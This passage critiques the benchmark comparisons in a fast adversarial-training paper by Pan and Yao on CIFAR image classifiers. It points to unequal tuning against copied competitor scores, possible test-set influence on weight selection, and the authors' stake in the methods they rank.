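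Copying a competitor's published score leaves the tuning unequal. On CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao's new method scored 26.6% with a nuclear-norm weight of 1, level with LIET's 26.64%. It reached 27.15% after a search over the weights of its two penalties, and nothing in their description suggests that LIET had a similar search. The paper reports the search results as AutoAttack accuracy, so if those figures also decided which weights to use, the test images influenced the choice. Retraining a competitor would at least show whether the new setup reproduces the published score. Three runs of LIET on CIFAR-10 would take just over two hours at the speed Pan and Yao measured.

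Pan and Yao also have a stake in the ranking. They helped design four of the six best fast methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack: LIET and the related FGSM-UAP, FGSM-CUAP and FGSM-FUAP. Both also worked on the constraint-relaxation attack. People who develop a method usually know which settings suit it, so it can benefit even if nobody intends to favour it. However, the top fast method on CIFAR-10 is NuAT, which other researchers designed, and Pan and Yao have published their code and configuration files. Teymourian and colleagues provide an outside comparison for several methods in the benchmark, but they did not test the four that Pan and Yao helped design.
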